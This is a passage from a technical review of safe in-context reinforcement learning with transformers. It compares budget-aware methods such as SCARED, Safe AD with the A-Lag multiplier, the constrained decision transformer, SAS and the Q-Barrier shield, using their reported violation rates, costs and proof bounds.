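The Ant result is the study's clearest counterexample to a general rule that violations come early. Under a fixed budget, an agent whose cost keeps rising will tend to become less safe with experience, breaking the budget more often late in deployment than at the start. The flat cost in navigation is weaker evidence against the rule, because there may be few violations at any stage with budgets of 10 to 50.

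Safe AD also responded badly to the budget. On the grid, its total return was relatively high with a small cost target and fell as the cost target grew, even though the larger target allowed more cost and Moeini and colleagues also raised the return target.

They attribute part of the difficulty to the data. A policy that takes both a return target and a cost target needs a very large dataset covering many combinations of the two. The grid data came from three cost limits (0, 2.5 and 5), but the data for continuous tasks all came from a limit of 0, so costs varied only as the learner progressed. For continuous actions, the transformer also learned by minimising squared error, which pulls its prediction towards the average of the recorded actions. If the teacher sometimes passed a hazard on the left and sometimes on the right, the average would lead straight through it. This may have contributed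 to the collisions, but the study did not test it.

On the grid, Moeini and colleagues also tried imitating a single optimal policy with random noise added to its actions, which avoids the need for learning histories. This shortcut failed on the edge-oriented rooms. They explain that the noise produces random movements rather than a record of how a learner explores and comes to avoid obstacles.

These results don't rule out imitation under a budget, and Kwon and colleagues later returned to Safe AD with a different teacher. On the grid, SCARED used about 1 million environment steps and 6 million parameters, while Safe AD used about 4 million steps, including its teacher's, and 25 million parameters, so more practice or a larger network doesn't explain SCARED's lead.

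### Context length and model size

The two methods also differ in what they need from the transformer. On SafeDarkRoom, Moeini and colleagues tested SCARED with contexts of 150, 1,500 and 3,000 steps and embedding widths of 32, 64 and 128. SCARED performed poorly with short contexts and much better with longer ones, while embedding width made little difference.

Safe AD showed the reverse pattern. It did best with a context of 100 steps and worse with 500 or 1,000, and its performance depended strongly on the number of layers. When trained on only 5% of its dataset, it behaved randomly in the test rooms. Moeini and colleagues suggest that learning which early events matter much later is harder from a fixed dataset than from online training, where the agent can experiment.

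Context length can affect when SCARED's violations happen. A context of 150 steps covers five full episodes on the grid, so the robot loses its record of a collision after about five more episodes and may then step on the same hazard again. Violations could therefore recur throughout the deployment, however well the robot explored at the start.

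## Transformers trained on safe learning histories

A transformer that imitates learning histories can learn only the behaviour they contain. Moeini and colleagues trained their version of Safe AD on PPO-Lagrangian histories, which show a policy improving but not how to search an unknown room with few constraint violations or what to do when little of the safety budget is left. In their distillation study, Kwon and colleagues kept the idea of Safe AD but replaced PPO-Lagrangian with a teacher they designed for the purpose.

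### A teacher that searches and then exploits

The teacher isn't given the speed limit or the locations of the goal and hazards. It works from the same observations, rewards and costs that the transformer will have. Each history covers K episodes on one training task. The safety budget is the same in all K episodes, and the remaining budget B resets to it at the start of each.

The teacher begins by searching, and it explores more when B is larger. On the grid, when it stands on a cell with moves it hasn't tried, it tries one with probability

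0.1 + 0.9 · B/15

and otherwise waits. With all 15 units left it always tries, and with 5 left it tries with probability 0.4. It never repeats a move that incurred cost. But it may not wait more than twice in a row, so even with nothing left it tries a new move about every 2.7 steps. A low budget slows the search without stopping it, and a robot that imitates this teacher will sometimes step on hazards after its budget has run out.

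The teacher stops searching at the first reward, which reveals the goal. It then takes the shortest path to the goal on which it has seen no cost, and stays there. In the navigation tasks, the teacher also switches at the first reward, and a path planner steers the robot. The planner penalizes ground close to a past collision. The penalty is 0.3 per small cell while at least half of the budget remains and 1,000 after that, so the robot will pass close to a known hazard early in an episode but take a long detour later.

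The speed tasks have no goal to find, and the teacher switches at the first cost. It starts slowly and raises its speed every 25 steps, by about 0.5 metres per second for HalfCheetah and 0.35 for Ant, until it exceeds the hidden limit. For each increase it needs enough budget left, at first about 2 units, so with a budget of 0 or 1 it doesn't search at all. After the first cost, it keeps narrowing down the limit. It runs at the slowest speed known to incur cost if the remaining budget allows, and otherwise at the fastest speed known to incur none.

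Kwon and colleagues recorded two versions of the teacher, and half of the training histories come from each. After the switch, the weaker version earns about half the return of the stronger one, because it makes random moves on the grid and uses less-trained controllers elsewhere. It is also less safe. In CarGoal, it exceeded the budget in 33.4% of episodes, compared with 12.7% for the stronger version.

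The transformer then learns to predict each action from the recent history, the return still to come and the remaining budget. The earlier Safe AD used the cost still to come in the recorded episode instead of the remaining budget. The difference matters when the teacher uses less than the full budget. If 10 units remain and the teacher incurs no further cost, the old input would be 0 and the new one is 10, so the transformer can now learn that it need not use up a large budget.

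### Fixed and varied budgets in the data

For the main models, Kwon and colleagues drew a new budget for each history from the same range as the test budgets. For comparison, they trained other models on histories that all had the largest budget in that range (15 on the grid).

If the teacher's budget is fixed at 15, its remaining budget falls to 3 only after it has incurred a cost of 12, and by then it has found several hazards. The training data therefore contain no episode that starts with a budget of 3 and an empty history, although the transformer may face that situation at test time.

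Kwon and colleagues measured the variety of the data by dividing the possible pairs of future return and remaining budget into 400 cells. On the grid task, the fixed-budget histories covered 179 cells, while the varied histories covered all 400. The varied histories were also spread more evenly over the cells in every environment.

Varied budgets helped most in SafeDarkRoom, where they raised Safe AD's final return (the mean over the last three episodes) by 0.167 and lowered its mean cost by about 0.8 and its violation rate by 0.085. In the two navigation tasks, the return nearly doubled, but Safe AD's cost also rose slightly. In Ant, the change in Safe AD's violation rate ranged from a fall of 0.135 to a rise of 0.300 across the three training seeds, so that result is inconclusive.

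Kwon and colleagues acknowledge a confound in the comparison. Test budgets vary, so the fixed-budget models are tested on starting budgets that were absent from their training. Some of the gain may come from matching the training budgets to the test budgets, and it's unclear how much comes from variety itself.

### Safer teachers do not always give safer students

On the grid, the teacher exceeded its budget in about 5% of its episodes, while Safe AD did so in 22.9%. In Ant, the figures were about 10% and 35.6%. In the other three environments, Safe AD exceeded its budget somewhat less often than the teacher. These comparisons are rough because the teacher ran only on training tasks, while Safe AD ran on test tasks. The edge-oriented layouts could explain the gap on the grid, but not the one in Ant, where the test limits come from the same range as the training limits.

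Kwon and colleagues also varied the share of histories from the stronger teacher, using half as many histories per task as for the main models. In HalfCheetah, Safe AD had a final return of 462.5 when trained only on the stronger teacher and 166.4 when trained only on the weaker one. But its violation rate was also higher with the stronger teacher, at 0.298 against 0.173, even though that teacher had exceeded its own budget about half as often. The violation rate was also higher with the stronger teacher in Ant, at 0.480 against 0.272. A plausible reason is that the stronger teacher holds its speed accurately just below the limit, so a student that copies it with small errors keeps crossing the limit.

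### A multiplier that responds to overspending

Safe AD receives the remaining budget as an input, but how it responds depends entirely on what it learned in training. If it exceeds the budget in one episode, nothing outside the network corrects it in the next. Kwon and colleagues therefore propose A-Lag (action-level Lagrangian), which adds a correction at test time without changing the weights.

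A-Lag needs one extra output from the transformer, a prediction ĉ(a) of the immediate cost of each action a. Kwon and colleagues measure ĉ in standard deviations of the cost per step in the training data. If the distilled policy chooses a with probability π(a), A-Lag chooses it with probability

π_λ(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(−λ · ĉ(a))

where λ ≥ 0 is a multiplier. This has the form of a soft shield, but a short-sighted one: ĉ covers only the next step, whereas the shielding study by Kwon and colleagues uses predicted future cost.

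The multiplier starts at 0 in each deployment. After episode k it changes to

λ_{k+1} = λ_k + η · (G_c(τ_k) − δ)/B_max

where η is a step size and B_max is the largest budget in the environment's range. If the result is below 0 or above a maximum λ_max, A-Lag uses the nearest allowed value.

In CarGoal, η = 10 and B_max = 50. If the budget is 20 and the first episode has a cost of 35, the multiplier rises from 0 to 10 × (35 − 20)/50 = 3. If the second episode has a cost of 10, the multiplier falls by 10 × (20 − 10)/50 = 2, to 1.

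If one action's predicted cost is one standard deviation above another's, A-Lag divides the odds of choosing it over the other by e³, or about 20, in the second episode, but by only 2.7 in the third. When the distilled policy strongly favors the costlier of two actions, that action can remain likely even with a multiplier of 3, which lowers a probability of 0.99 only to about 0.83.

As long as λ stays between its bounds, it is proportional to the total overspend so far. In the example the overspends are 15 and −10, which add up to 5, and 10 × 5/50 = 1. A cheap episode therefore earns back leeway for a later one. That suits a limit on average cost better than the limit on every episode that Kwon and colleagues adopt. (With a budget of 0, no episode can be under budget, so the multiplier can never fall.)

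Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a fixed history, raising the multiplier λ never raises the expected predicted cost of the next action. This expected cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the predicted cost ĉ under π_λ, so λ has no effect when all available actions have the same predicted cost. They state that the result does not guarantee a lower cost over the whole episode, because different actions lead to different later situations. For example, a robot two steps from a hazard may incur the same immediate cost whether it walks towards the hazard or away from it.

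They set λ_max on training tasks, choosing the largest tested value up to which the final return stayed above 75% of its level without a multiplier. λ_max was 1 on the grid, 10 in CarGoal and HalfCheetah, and 30 in PointGoal and Ant. A-Lag therefore needs no tuning on the test task, but its designers decide in advance how much return they will accept losing.

### Violations in the first episode and afterwards

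Because λ starts at 0, A-Lag runs the plain distilled policy throughout the first episode of a deployment and cannot prevent violations there. In Kwon and colleagues' per-episode plots, which average over test tasks, budgets and three seeds, A-Lag's violation rate and excess cost both fall after the first episode in all five environments.

This is the most direct evidence in the in-context studies that violations are more common at the start. The multiplier is one possible cause. Another is that the transformer has a record of the task from the second episode on. In HalfCheetah and Ant, the mean cost of Safe AD also drops sharply after the first episode, without any multiplier.

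In those two tasks, some of the early cost comes from the training data. The teacher finds the speed limit by exceeding it, and it can raise its speed about seven times in a 200-step episode, so it probably incurs its first cost in the first or second episode. A student that imitates it well should do the same. In HalfCheetah the return falls together with the cost, as expected from an agent that runs too fast at first and then slows down. A teacher that approached the limit differently might produce a different curve, so the early peak isn't evidence that every adapting agent must have one.

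Safe AD in Ant is an exception. Its violation rate drops at the second episode and then rises again over the rest of the deployment, while A-Lag's stays low. One possible explanation is that the transformer loses the record of its first search. Its context in the speed tasks holds 400 steps, or two episodes, so that record gradually drops out from the third episode on. If no recent step has incurred a cost, the transformer may then start to search again. Kwon and colleagues don't test this explanation, and it can't fully account for the rise, because HalfCheetah has the same context length and no reported rise.

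Forgetting may matter more on the grid because the transformer's context there holds only the last 100 steps, or just over three full-length episodes. Forgetting may also matter more for SCARED with a short context.

Here too, the first episode can account for at most 1/(K·v) of the violating episodes, where v is the violation rate. This limit is 28% for Safe AD in Ant and at most 36% in the navigation tasks, with or without A-Lag. In these cases, as on the grid, most violating episodes therefore come after the first, even where the first episode has the highest violation rate. In HalfCheetah, and for A-Lag in Ant, the limit is above 50%, so it doesn't show whether most violating episodes come later.

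The multiplier may be slow to help on the grid. On training tasks, it peaked around the tenth episode on the grid, compared with the first three episodes in the navigation and speed tasks. A single overrun of 5 on the grid raises the multiplier by a third of its maximum.

### What the multiplier adds

Each table cell lists Safe AD first, then A-Lag with the multiplier held at zero, then A-Lag as designed. In the navigation tasks, the final return is the share of episodes in which the robot reaches the goal.

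| Environment | Final return | Mean episode cost | Violation rate | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 0.894, 0.877, 0.832 | 3.85, 3.64, 3.45 | 0.229, 0.209, 0.180 | 0.60, 0.54, 0.39 |
| PointGoal | 0.173, 0.156, 0.164 | 10.04, 10.20, 9.69 | 0.139, 0.139, 0.137 | 4.20, 4.24, 3.88 |
| CarGoal | 0.489, 0.506, 0.461 | 14.77, 14.28, 11.80 | 0.207, 0.201, 0.164 | 5.84, 5.72, 3.99 |
| HalfCheetah | 206.7, 220.9, 218.5 | 3.70, 3.89, 3.59 | 0.123, 0.182, 0.158 | 2.46, 2.20, 1.99 |
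| Ant | 350.9, 289.0, 286.4 | 5.55, 3.54, 4.08 | 0.356, 0.210, 0.184 | 2.17, 1.56, 2.23 |

A-Lag has a lower mean cost than Safe AD in all five environments, but also a lower final return in four. Its return is about 18% lower in Ant and between 5% and 7% lower in the other three. A-Lag does not have both a lower violation rate and a higher final return than Safe AD in any environment.

But the comparison with Safe AD mixes the effect of the multiplier with variation between training runs. Kwon and colleagues trained the two models separately, and the policies came out different despite having the same training objective. The middle figures, with the multiplier held at zero, separate the two effects. In Ant, A-Lag already returns 61.9 less than Safe AD with the multiplier at zero, and turning it on lowers the return by only another 2.6. Most of the fall in the violation rate, from 0.356 to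 0.210, is also unrelated to the multiplier. In HalfCheetah, the training variation raises the violation rate instead, so A-Lag violates its budget more often than Safe AD, though less often than it would without the multiplier.

On its own, the multiplier lowered the violation rate in all five environments, though barely in PointGoal. The improvement was clearest in CarGoal, where cost fell in all three seeds, by 2.5 on average, but the success rate also dropped from 0.506 to 0.461.

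In Ant, the violation rate is lower with the multiplier (0.184 versus 0.210), but the excess cost is higher (2.23 versus 1.56). Dividing excess cost by violation rate shows that a violating episode exceeds its budget by an average of about 12 with the multiplier and about 7 without it. Most of the rise in mean cost comes from one training seed, where it rose by 1.45; in the other two it changed by −0.06 and +0.22. Kwon and colleagues don't explain the larger overruns. Relying on a prediction of immediate cost could plausibly cause them, because a running robot can't slow down in one step, and an action with a low predicted cost may leave it moving too fast a moment later.

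Kwon and colleagues compared A-Lag, which adapts the multiplier, with fixed multipliers chosen on training tasks, and neither was consistently better. On the grid, a fixed value of 0.3 gave almost the same return and cost as A-Lag, with a violation rate of 0.190 against A-Lag's 0.180. In Ant, a fixed value of 10 gave fewer violations, less excess cost and a slightly lower return. A-Lag did better in CarGoal, with a violation rate of 0.164 against 0.187, but it also penalised cost much more heavily than the fixed value there, which was only 0.3. No experiment compared the two at equal penalty strength. A fixed multiplier has the advantage of working from the first step of the first episode, but Kwon and colleagues don't report its violation rate in that episode.

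A-Lag's advantage over Safe AD also depends on the training data. Kwon and colleagues compared the two methods in each environment at several shares of histories from the stronger teacher, and A-Lag's mean cost was the lower one in 16 of the 25 comparisons. In Ant, with data only from the weaker teacher, A-Lag's mean cost was 18.95 and Safe AD's was 6.15.

### The constrained decision transformer as a baseline

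Safe AD takes its return and budget inputs from an older method, the constrained decision transformer (CDT). In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) wanted a policy that learns from a fixed dataset but still lets the user change the balance of return and safety at deployment. According to *CORMA* (2026), which builds on CDT, the user sets a target return and a budget, and after each step the program subtracts the reward from the target and the cost from the budget. With a target of 100 and a budget of 10, a step with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1 changes the inputs to 98 and 9. The transformer then predicts the next action from these numbers and the last few steps.

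Kwon and colleagues trained a version of CDT on the same teacher histories. On the grid, it hardly ever found the goal and had a final return of 0.010. It also had the lowest violation rate of the three methods there, 0.108, which shows that a violation rate means little without the return.

In the speed tasks, CDT got more reward than Safe AD but exceeded its cost budget by much more. In Ant, the two had almost the same violation rate (0.364 for CDT and 0.356 for Safe AD), but CDT's excess cost was 40.5, compared with 2.2 for Safe AD. This means that when CDT exceeded its budget, it did so by about 111 on average, compared with about 6 for Safe AD. In PointGoal, CDT reached the goal nearly twice as often as Safe AD, with a mean cost of 16.98, compared with 10.04 for Safe AD.

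*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a reason for exceeding the budget in this way. CDT treats its two inputs alike, although the return is a target that the agent may miss and the budget is a limit that it should not cross. The same criticism applies to Safe AD, which also feeds both numbers into the network in the same way. However, the implementation of CDT may matter more here. Kwon and colleagues put the return and budget at the front of the context, whereas the original CDT receives them at every step, and they did not tune CDT separately. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the original method.

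### Changing the context instead of the action

A-Lag changes the probabilities of actions after the transformer has computed them. SAS (Self-Alignment for Safety), introduced by Han, Kim and Lee (2026) in *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, changes what the transformer reads. Before the agent takes its first step, SAS generates imaginary episodes and gives the agent a piece of a promising one as if it were the agent's own recent past. Unlike A-Lag, SAS can therefore affect the first episode.

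It needs a transformer that can predict the next state as well as the next action. It also needs an estimate ρ(s, a) of how often the trained agent visits each state and takes each action there. Han and colleagues call −log ρ(s, a) the *energy* of a step, so unfamiliar steps have high energy. By default, the procedure is as follows:

1. Imagine five episodes from the real starting state and note the highest energy in each.
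2. Keep the episode whose highest energy is lowest, and cut out the five steps that lead up to that point.
3. Use this piece as a provisional prompt and imagine five more episodes.
4. Count the steps in each that pass a second test, a Lyapunov condition. It requires a measure of risk based on energy not to increase from one step to the next.
5. Keep the episode with the most such steps, cut out a piece in the same way, and place it in the context for the real episode.

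Neither test uses the cost signal. The method relies on training data from experts that mostly avoid hazards, so that familiar states tend to be safe. This would be a problem in an edge-oriented dark room, where SAS would favour the familiar cells near the centre and keep the robot away from most of the hazards but also from the goal.

On 12 navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark, SAS lowered the average cost of a plain decision transformer from 1.24 to 1.03 times the limit, and that of CDT from 1.18 to 0.895 times the limit. Average returns rose slightly in both cases. In a control experiment, with averages reported on Han and colleagues' poster, the plain transformer received a random piece of an imagined episode as its prompt, and its average cost was 1.125 times the limit. More than half of its improvement therefore came from having an imagined prompt at all, rather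 than from choosing a safe one.

The agent also still touched something in most episodes, with the share of episodes with any cost falling only from 89% to 87%. On eight tasks from another benchmark, Bullet-Safety-Gym, SAS cut CDT's average cost from 1.04 to 0.37 times the limit but also halved its average return, from 0.68 to 0.34. This drop in return doesn't fit the claim on Han and colleagues' poster that SAS improves return across both benchmarks.

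Han and colleagues also bound the probability that the selected episode leaves the familiar region, and this bound shrinks towards zero as SAS imagines more episodes. The bound concerns an imagined episode, so it can't guarantee anything about the real one unless the learned model is accurate. The proof also seems to have a gap. Its first term is the probability that *every* step of every imagined episode has too high an energy, although a single such step is enough for an episode to leave the region. Suppose each step independently has a 10% chance of having too high an energy, and SAS imagines five episodes of ten steps. The chance that all five leave the region is then about 12%, while the formula in the proof would give 10⁻⁵⁰.

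Han and colleagues average SAS's results over 20 evaluation episodes, so the results show little about when violations happen. SAS also does not use the costs the agent incurs, so it adds nothing that would make the agent safer in the tenth episode than in the first.

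## A shield placed over an in-context agent

A-Lag penalises only the predicted cost of the next step, and it can't act until the first episode ends. The Q-Barrier shield, which Kwon and colleagues released in May 2026, predicts the cost of the rest of the episode and acts from the first step. They placed it over SCARED, Moeini and colleagues' budget-aware transformer, and compared the result with SCARED alone on the same three families of tasks.

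### From the history to a margin

The robot's position in a dark room doesn't reveal whether the next cell is hazardous, but its history may. Q-Barrier therefore judges actions from the same record that the policy reads. At each step:

1. An encoder compresses the history and the current state into a vector, the *latent state*.
2. Two small networks turn the latent state into two versions. The policy uses one to compute its action probabilities, and four cost critics use the other.
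3. Each critic predicts how much cost each candidate action will lead to by the end of the episode. The shield keeps the highest of the four predictions.
4. The shield subtracts that prediction from the remaining budget. The result is the action's margin. (In Ni and Kamgarpour's work, a margin describes a whole policy. Here it describes a single action.)

Suppose 3 units of budget remain and the critics predict costs of 2, 2.5, 3.5 and 4. The average is 3, which would pass, but the highest prediction gives a margin of −1. Kwon and colleagues use the highest so that one critic's underestimate can't get a dangerous action approved. However, all four critics learn from the same training rooms, so they can share a mistake. Hazards near the edge are uncommon in training, so at test time all four may rate the edge as safer than it is.

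Training also produces a latent dynamics model, which predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action, and two networks that predict the immediate reward and cost. The shield uses none of these when it chooses an action, but training them affects the policy by changing the encoder they share with it.

In the dark room, the shield checks every action. Actions in the other tasks are continuous, so the shield samples eight from the policy and chooses among those.

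### One decision under each rule

Take a robot with 3 units of budget left and three possible moves:

| Move | Policy probability | Predicted cost | Margin | Soft shield | Hard shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.6 | 5 | −2 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Up | 0.3 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Right | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 0.28 | 1 |

The soft rule multiplies each policy probability by exp(−excess), which gives 0.6 × e⁻² = 0.081 for left, 0.3 × e⁻⁰·⁵ = 0.182 for up, and an unchanged 0.1 for right. Dividing these by their sum, 0.363, gives the probabilities in the table. The hard shield allows only the move to the right.

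Under the soft shield, the robot still makes an over-budget move 72% of the time, compared with 90% without a shield. Going left becomes much less likely, but going up, which is also over budget, becomes more likely. The mean predicted cost falls from 4.15 to 3.15, which is still above the robot's remaining budget.

The remaining budget also stops affecting the soft rule once every move would exceed it, because it then contributes the same factor to every product and the rescaling cancels that factor. If the policy's own probabilities stay the same, the soft shield gives the same move probabilities to a robot that has just used up its budget and one that has overspent by 10. In this example, both robots would move right 74% of the time.

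The strength of the rule also depends on the units used to measure cost. If each unit were twice as large, every excess would halve, and the robot would make an over-budget move 82% of the time.

### What the two bounds cover

Kwon and colleagues prove one bound for a single step and another for a whole episode. Write Q for the highest of the four predictions, z_t for the latent state and B_t for the remaining budget. Let V(z) be the lowest predicted cost among the candidate actions in latent state z. The best available margin at step t is then

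m_t = B_t − V(z_t)

If m_t is at least zero, the critics predict that at least one candidate fits the budget. Suppose that the agent takes an action a_t with margin b_t. The one-step bound is

m_{t+1} ≥ b_t − β_t − Lε

It has two error terms:

- **Bellman residual, β_t.** This is the amount by which Q(z_t, a_t) falls short of the actual cost of the step plus the predicted cost of the cheapest next action. It is zero if there is no shortfall.
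- **Latent prediction error, Lε.** Here ε is the largest error that the latent dynamics model makes about the next latent state, and L is the most that the predicted cost can change per unit of change in the latent state.

The proof is mostly bookkeeping. The remaining budget falls by the actual cost C_{t+1}, so

m_{t+1} = b_t + [Q(z_t, a_t) − C_{t+1} − V(ẑ_{t+1})] + [V(ẑ_{t+1}) − V(z_{t+1})]

where ẑ_{t+1} is the latent state that the model predicted. The first bracket is never below −β_t, and the second is never below −Lε. If the robot in the example goes right, with a margin of 2, and the error terms are 0.3 and 0.2, then at the next step some action will have a margin of at least 1.5.

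Adding up these steps gives the episode bound. It needs a third term, the *selection gap* σ_t, because the agent doesn't always take the cheapest action:

G_c(τ) − δ ≤ −m_0 + Σ_t (σ_t + β_t + Lε)

The selection gap is the predicted cost of the action taken minus the lowest predicted cost available. In the example, it is 4 for left, 2.5 for up and 0 for right, so the soft shield adds about 2.1 to the bound on average in this decision. The hard shield adds nothing here, but it can add to the bound when several moves fit the budget and the robot doesn't take the one with the lowest predicted cost.

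Neither bound limits the errors. Suppose, for example, that the critics predict zero cost for every action in every state. The selection gap and the latent prediction error are then always zero, m_0 equals δ, and the Bellman residual at each step is the cost that the agent incurs. The episode bound becomes G_c(τ) − δ ≤ G_c(τ) − δ, which holds however many hazards the robot hits. Because the theorem holds even for these useless critics, it can't certify trained critics on its own.

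Certifying an episode would require knowing in advance that the errors will be small in an unfamiliar task. Kwon and colleagues measured them afterwards, on 50 test tasks per environment. The critics avoided underestimating, in the theorem's sense, on about 90% of steps in Point, Car and Ant, but on only 72% in SafeDarkRoom and 70.5% in HalfCheetah. The mean residual in SafeDarkRoom was about 67 in the critics' internal units, compared with less than 1 in the other environments. Those units may differ between environments, so the figure is hard to convert into budget, but a sum of such terms over 30 steps would hardly support a tight bound. Kwon and colleagues describe these measurements as residuals, not safety certificates.

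Part of the mismatch arises because the critics train on discounted costs, while both bounds use undiscounted ones. With γ = 0.99 and a future cost of 5, discounting alone would produce a shortfall of 0.05 per step. Taking the highest of the four predictions doesn't reliably remove the shortfall. It did better than the average prediction in SafeDarkRoom, Car and Ant, but slightly worse in Point and HalfCheetah. Taking the highest prediction also raises the estimate for the next step, so the current estimate must be higher to avoid a shortfall.

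In continuous tasks, the bounds also compare the chosen action only with the lowest-cost of eight sampled candidates, so they don't account for a much safer action that the policy didn't propose.

### Adaptation with and without the shield

Kwon and colleagues averaged each agent's performance over 100 test tasks and 100 budgets. The table's middle columns come from the adaptation curves, with SCARED first and the shielded agent second. The last two columns give the shielded agent's change relative to SCARED, averaged over all budget levels in the budget sweep.

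| Environment | Mean return | Mean episode cost | Total return in the sweep | Average cost in the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 0.62, 0.90 | 1.66, 0.87 | +54.4% | −44.1% |
| Point | – | 4.0, 2.99 (from episode 3) | +36.3% | −2.1% |
| Car | – | 2.95, 2.37 (from episode 2) | +10.1% | −1.0% |
| HalfCheetah | 252.8, 154.3 | 1.84, 0.35 | −39.1% | −81.3% |
| Ant | 247.8, 324.4 | 1.34, 0.34 | +31.0% | −74.2% |

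The shield immediately improves both measures in SafeDarkRoom and Ant. In SafeDarkRoom, it also lowers the upper bound that mean cost places on how often an agent can exceed its budget. If mean cost doesn't fall as the budget rises, that bound is 32% of episodes for SCARED and 17% for the shielded agent.

In the navigation tasks, the shielded agent has a higher cost than SCARED at first, but a lower cost from the third episode in Point and from the second in Car. From then on, its mean cost is about 25% lower in Point and 20% lower in Car. Over the whole sweep, however, average cost falls by only 2.1% and 1.0%, because the higher cost at the start cancels nearly all of the later reduction.

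We can roughly estimate the extra cost from those figures if we assume that a deployment lasts 20 episodes, as in the other two in-context studies, and that the sweep and the curves describe similar runs. On those assumptions, the shielded agent's first episode in Car costs about 10 more than SCARED's, and its first two episodes in Point together cost about 16 more. That could be enough to exceed the smallest budget in these tasks, which is 10. But the extra cost may fall mainly in deployments with larger budgets, and we can't tell from a pooled mean whether it does.

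Along with its early cost, the shielded agent has a higher return from the start in both tasks. In Car, its return passes 0.9 by the fifth episode, about two episodes before SCARED's does. Both the cost and the return are what one would expect from a robot that heads outwards sooner, since the goals and most of the hazards lie near the edge at test time. In the first episode, the critics have little history to use, and their training gives them little basis for predicting hazards near the edge.

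Kwon and colleagues' constraint permits this because it limits only the average cost over the deployment. The shield is stricter, since it compares predicted cost with a budget that resets each episode, and savings from earlier episodes do not carry over. The higher first-episode cost in Point and Car is a disadvantage for a user who needs every episode to stay within budget, but it barely shows in the averaged results.

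The shield is conservative on HalfCheetah, where it cuts cost by 81% but also cuts return by 39%. The shielded agent's mean cost is 0.35, well below the average budget of 2.5. On Ant, the agent leaves about as much of its budget unused and its return still rises, so low cost alone doesn't explain the lost return on HalfCheetah.

Kwon and colleagues suggest that the latent dynamics model is the cause. Its prediction error in HalfCheetah was 0.046, about five times the next largest, and they argue that such errors can make the shield more conservative. Their diagnostics weaken this explanation. The bound depends on how much the error in the latent state changes the predicted cost, and that change was smaller in HalfCheetah than in any other environment (0.043, against 0.051 in Ant and 0.36 in SafeDarkRoom). The critics' frequent underestimates of cost in HalfCheetah don't explain the result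 either, because they should make the shield too permissive. The latent dynamics model also isn't used to choose actions, so its errors could affect behaviour only through training.

The critics' training target may also make the shield cautious. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a proof that a critic trained on executed actions estimates the value of the policy with its filter. In Kwon and colleagues' pseudocode, however, the target takes the next action from the policy alone. The critics would then predict the cost as if the shield stopped working after the current step, which overstates the danger if the shield works. This could make the shield too strict in all five environments, so it doesn't explain why only HalfCheetah loses return.

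### Budgets near zero

In the sweep, the shielded agent kept its average episode cost within most budgets, except those near zero, where even a small leftover cost is too much. The form of the soft rule contributes to these violations. With no budget left, every action with a positive predicted cost is over budget, and the rule only compares their predicted costs. If one action has a predicted cost of 0.1 and another 0.5, the soft shield lowers the odds of choosing the second over the first by only a third. A gap of 4 between the predicted costs would lower them by 98%.

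The soft shield is therefore weakest when the differences in cost are small, and when the budget is near zero, those small differences determine whether the agent stays within it. The hard rule would always choose the action with a predicted cost of 0.1 here. But it couldn't guarantee a cost of zero either, since the prediction could be wrong and even the lowest-cost candidate might have a cost above zero.

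No published comparison gives a violation rate or an excess cost for Q-Barrier. The later distillation study by Kwon and colleagues reports both but leaves out SCARED and Q-Barrier because they learn by interacting with the training tasks, while the distilled agents learn from stored histories.

### How much choice the shield leaves

Kwon and colleagues prefer the soft shield because it leaves every candidate available, which should help most in early episodes, when the critics have the least information about the task. They tested this by running the hard and soft shields with the same trained network. The two performed similarly in most environments, but in SafeDarkRoom the hard shield had slightly lower cost and slightly lower return.

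The soft shield may already put most of its probability on low-risk moves, which is the explanation they favour for the grid. Alternatively, most moves may fit within the budget, so neither rule changes anything. In that case, the worked decision, where one rule allows over-budget moves 72% of the time and the other forbids them, would be unusual.

Two quantities help distinguish these readings. *Candidate feasibility* is the share of candidates with a margin of at least zero. When it is 1, both shields leave the policy's choice unchanged. The *executed margin* is the margin of the action the agent takes. In the worked decision, a third of the candidates are feasible, and the mean executed margin is −0.15 under the soft shield and 2 under the hard one. A high mean executed margin can come from a strict shield or a large budget, so it measures permissiveness only when read together with candidate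 feasibility.

Feasible actions may also become infeasible from one step to the next. Kwon and colleagues prove that an action stays within budget if its margin is at least the change in the remaining budget plus the largest possible change in its predicted cost. The move to the right, with a margin of 2, would remain available after a step that cost 1 if its predicted cost rose by no more than 1. The result applies mainly to grids, because in continuous tasks the shield draws new candidates at every step and is unlikely to draw the same action twice.

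Sampling also restricts choice because every sampled action may exceed the budget. If the policy puts 90% of its probability on over-budget actions, as in the worked decision, the chance that none of eight sampled actions fits the budget is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The chance is about 66% with four samples and 3% with 32. When no sample fits, the hard shield allows only the lowest-cost one, even though the policy could have proposed a better action.

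Kwon and colleagues tried 4, 8, 16 and 32 candidates. In the navigation tasks, the number of candidates hardly affected return or cost under either rule. In the velocity tasks, larger sets tended to raise both return and cost, and did so consistently in HalfCheetah and Ant under the hard rule.

The rise in cost is surprising because adding candidates can only lower the mean predicted cost of the chosen action or leave it the same. With a single candidate, the shield has no choice to make and leaves the policy unchanged. With more candidates, its choice gets closer to the full soft or hard rule. Kwon and colleagues suggest that a larger set contains more high-return actions that are also more costly. But the shield doesn't rank candidates by return, so that can't fully explain the rise.

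The hard–soft comparison in HalfCheetah is equally odd. The hard shield earned a higher return at a higher actual cost than the soft shield, even though the hard rule's predicted cost is never higher than the soft rule's for the same set of candidates. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to the hard rule's sensitivity to small errors near the threshold. Both results suggest that the critics predict actual cost poorly in HalfCheetah. Searching through more candidates may make this worse, because the lowest of 32 noisy predictions is often an underestimate.

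### Did the shield cause the gains?

The shielded agent differs from SCARED in more than the shield. Kwon and colleagues trained the critics and the latent dynamics model together with the policy, in the same number of training rounds as SCARED. All of them share the encoder, so the extra training objectives also change the task information that the policy receives. Such objectives can improve a policy even without filtering, and they cite earlier work in which predicting the environment led to better representations.

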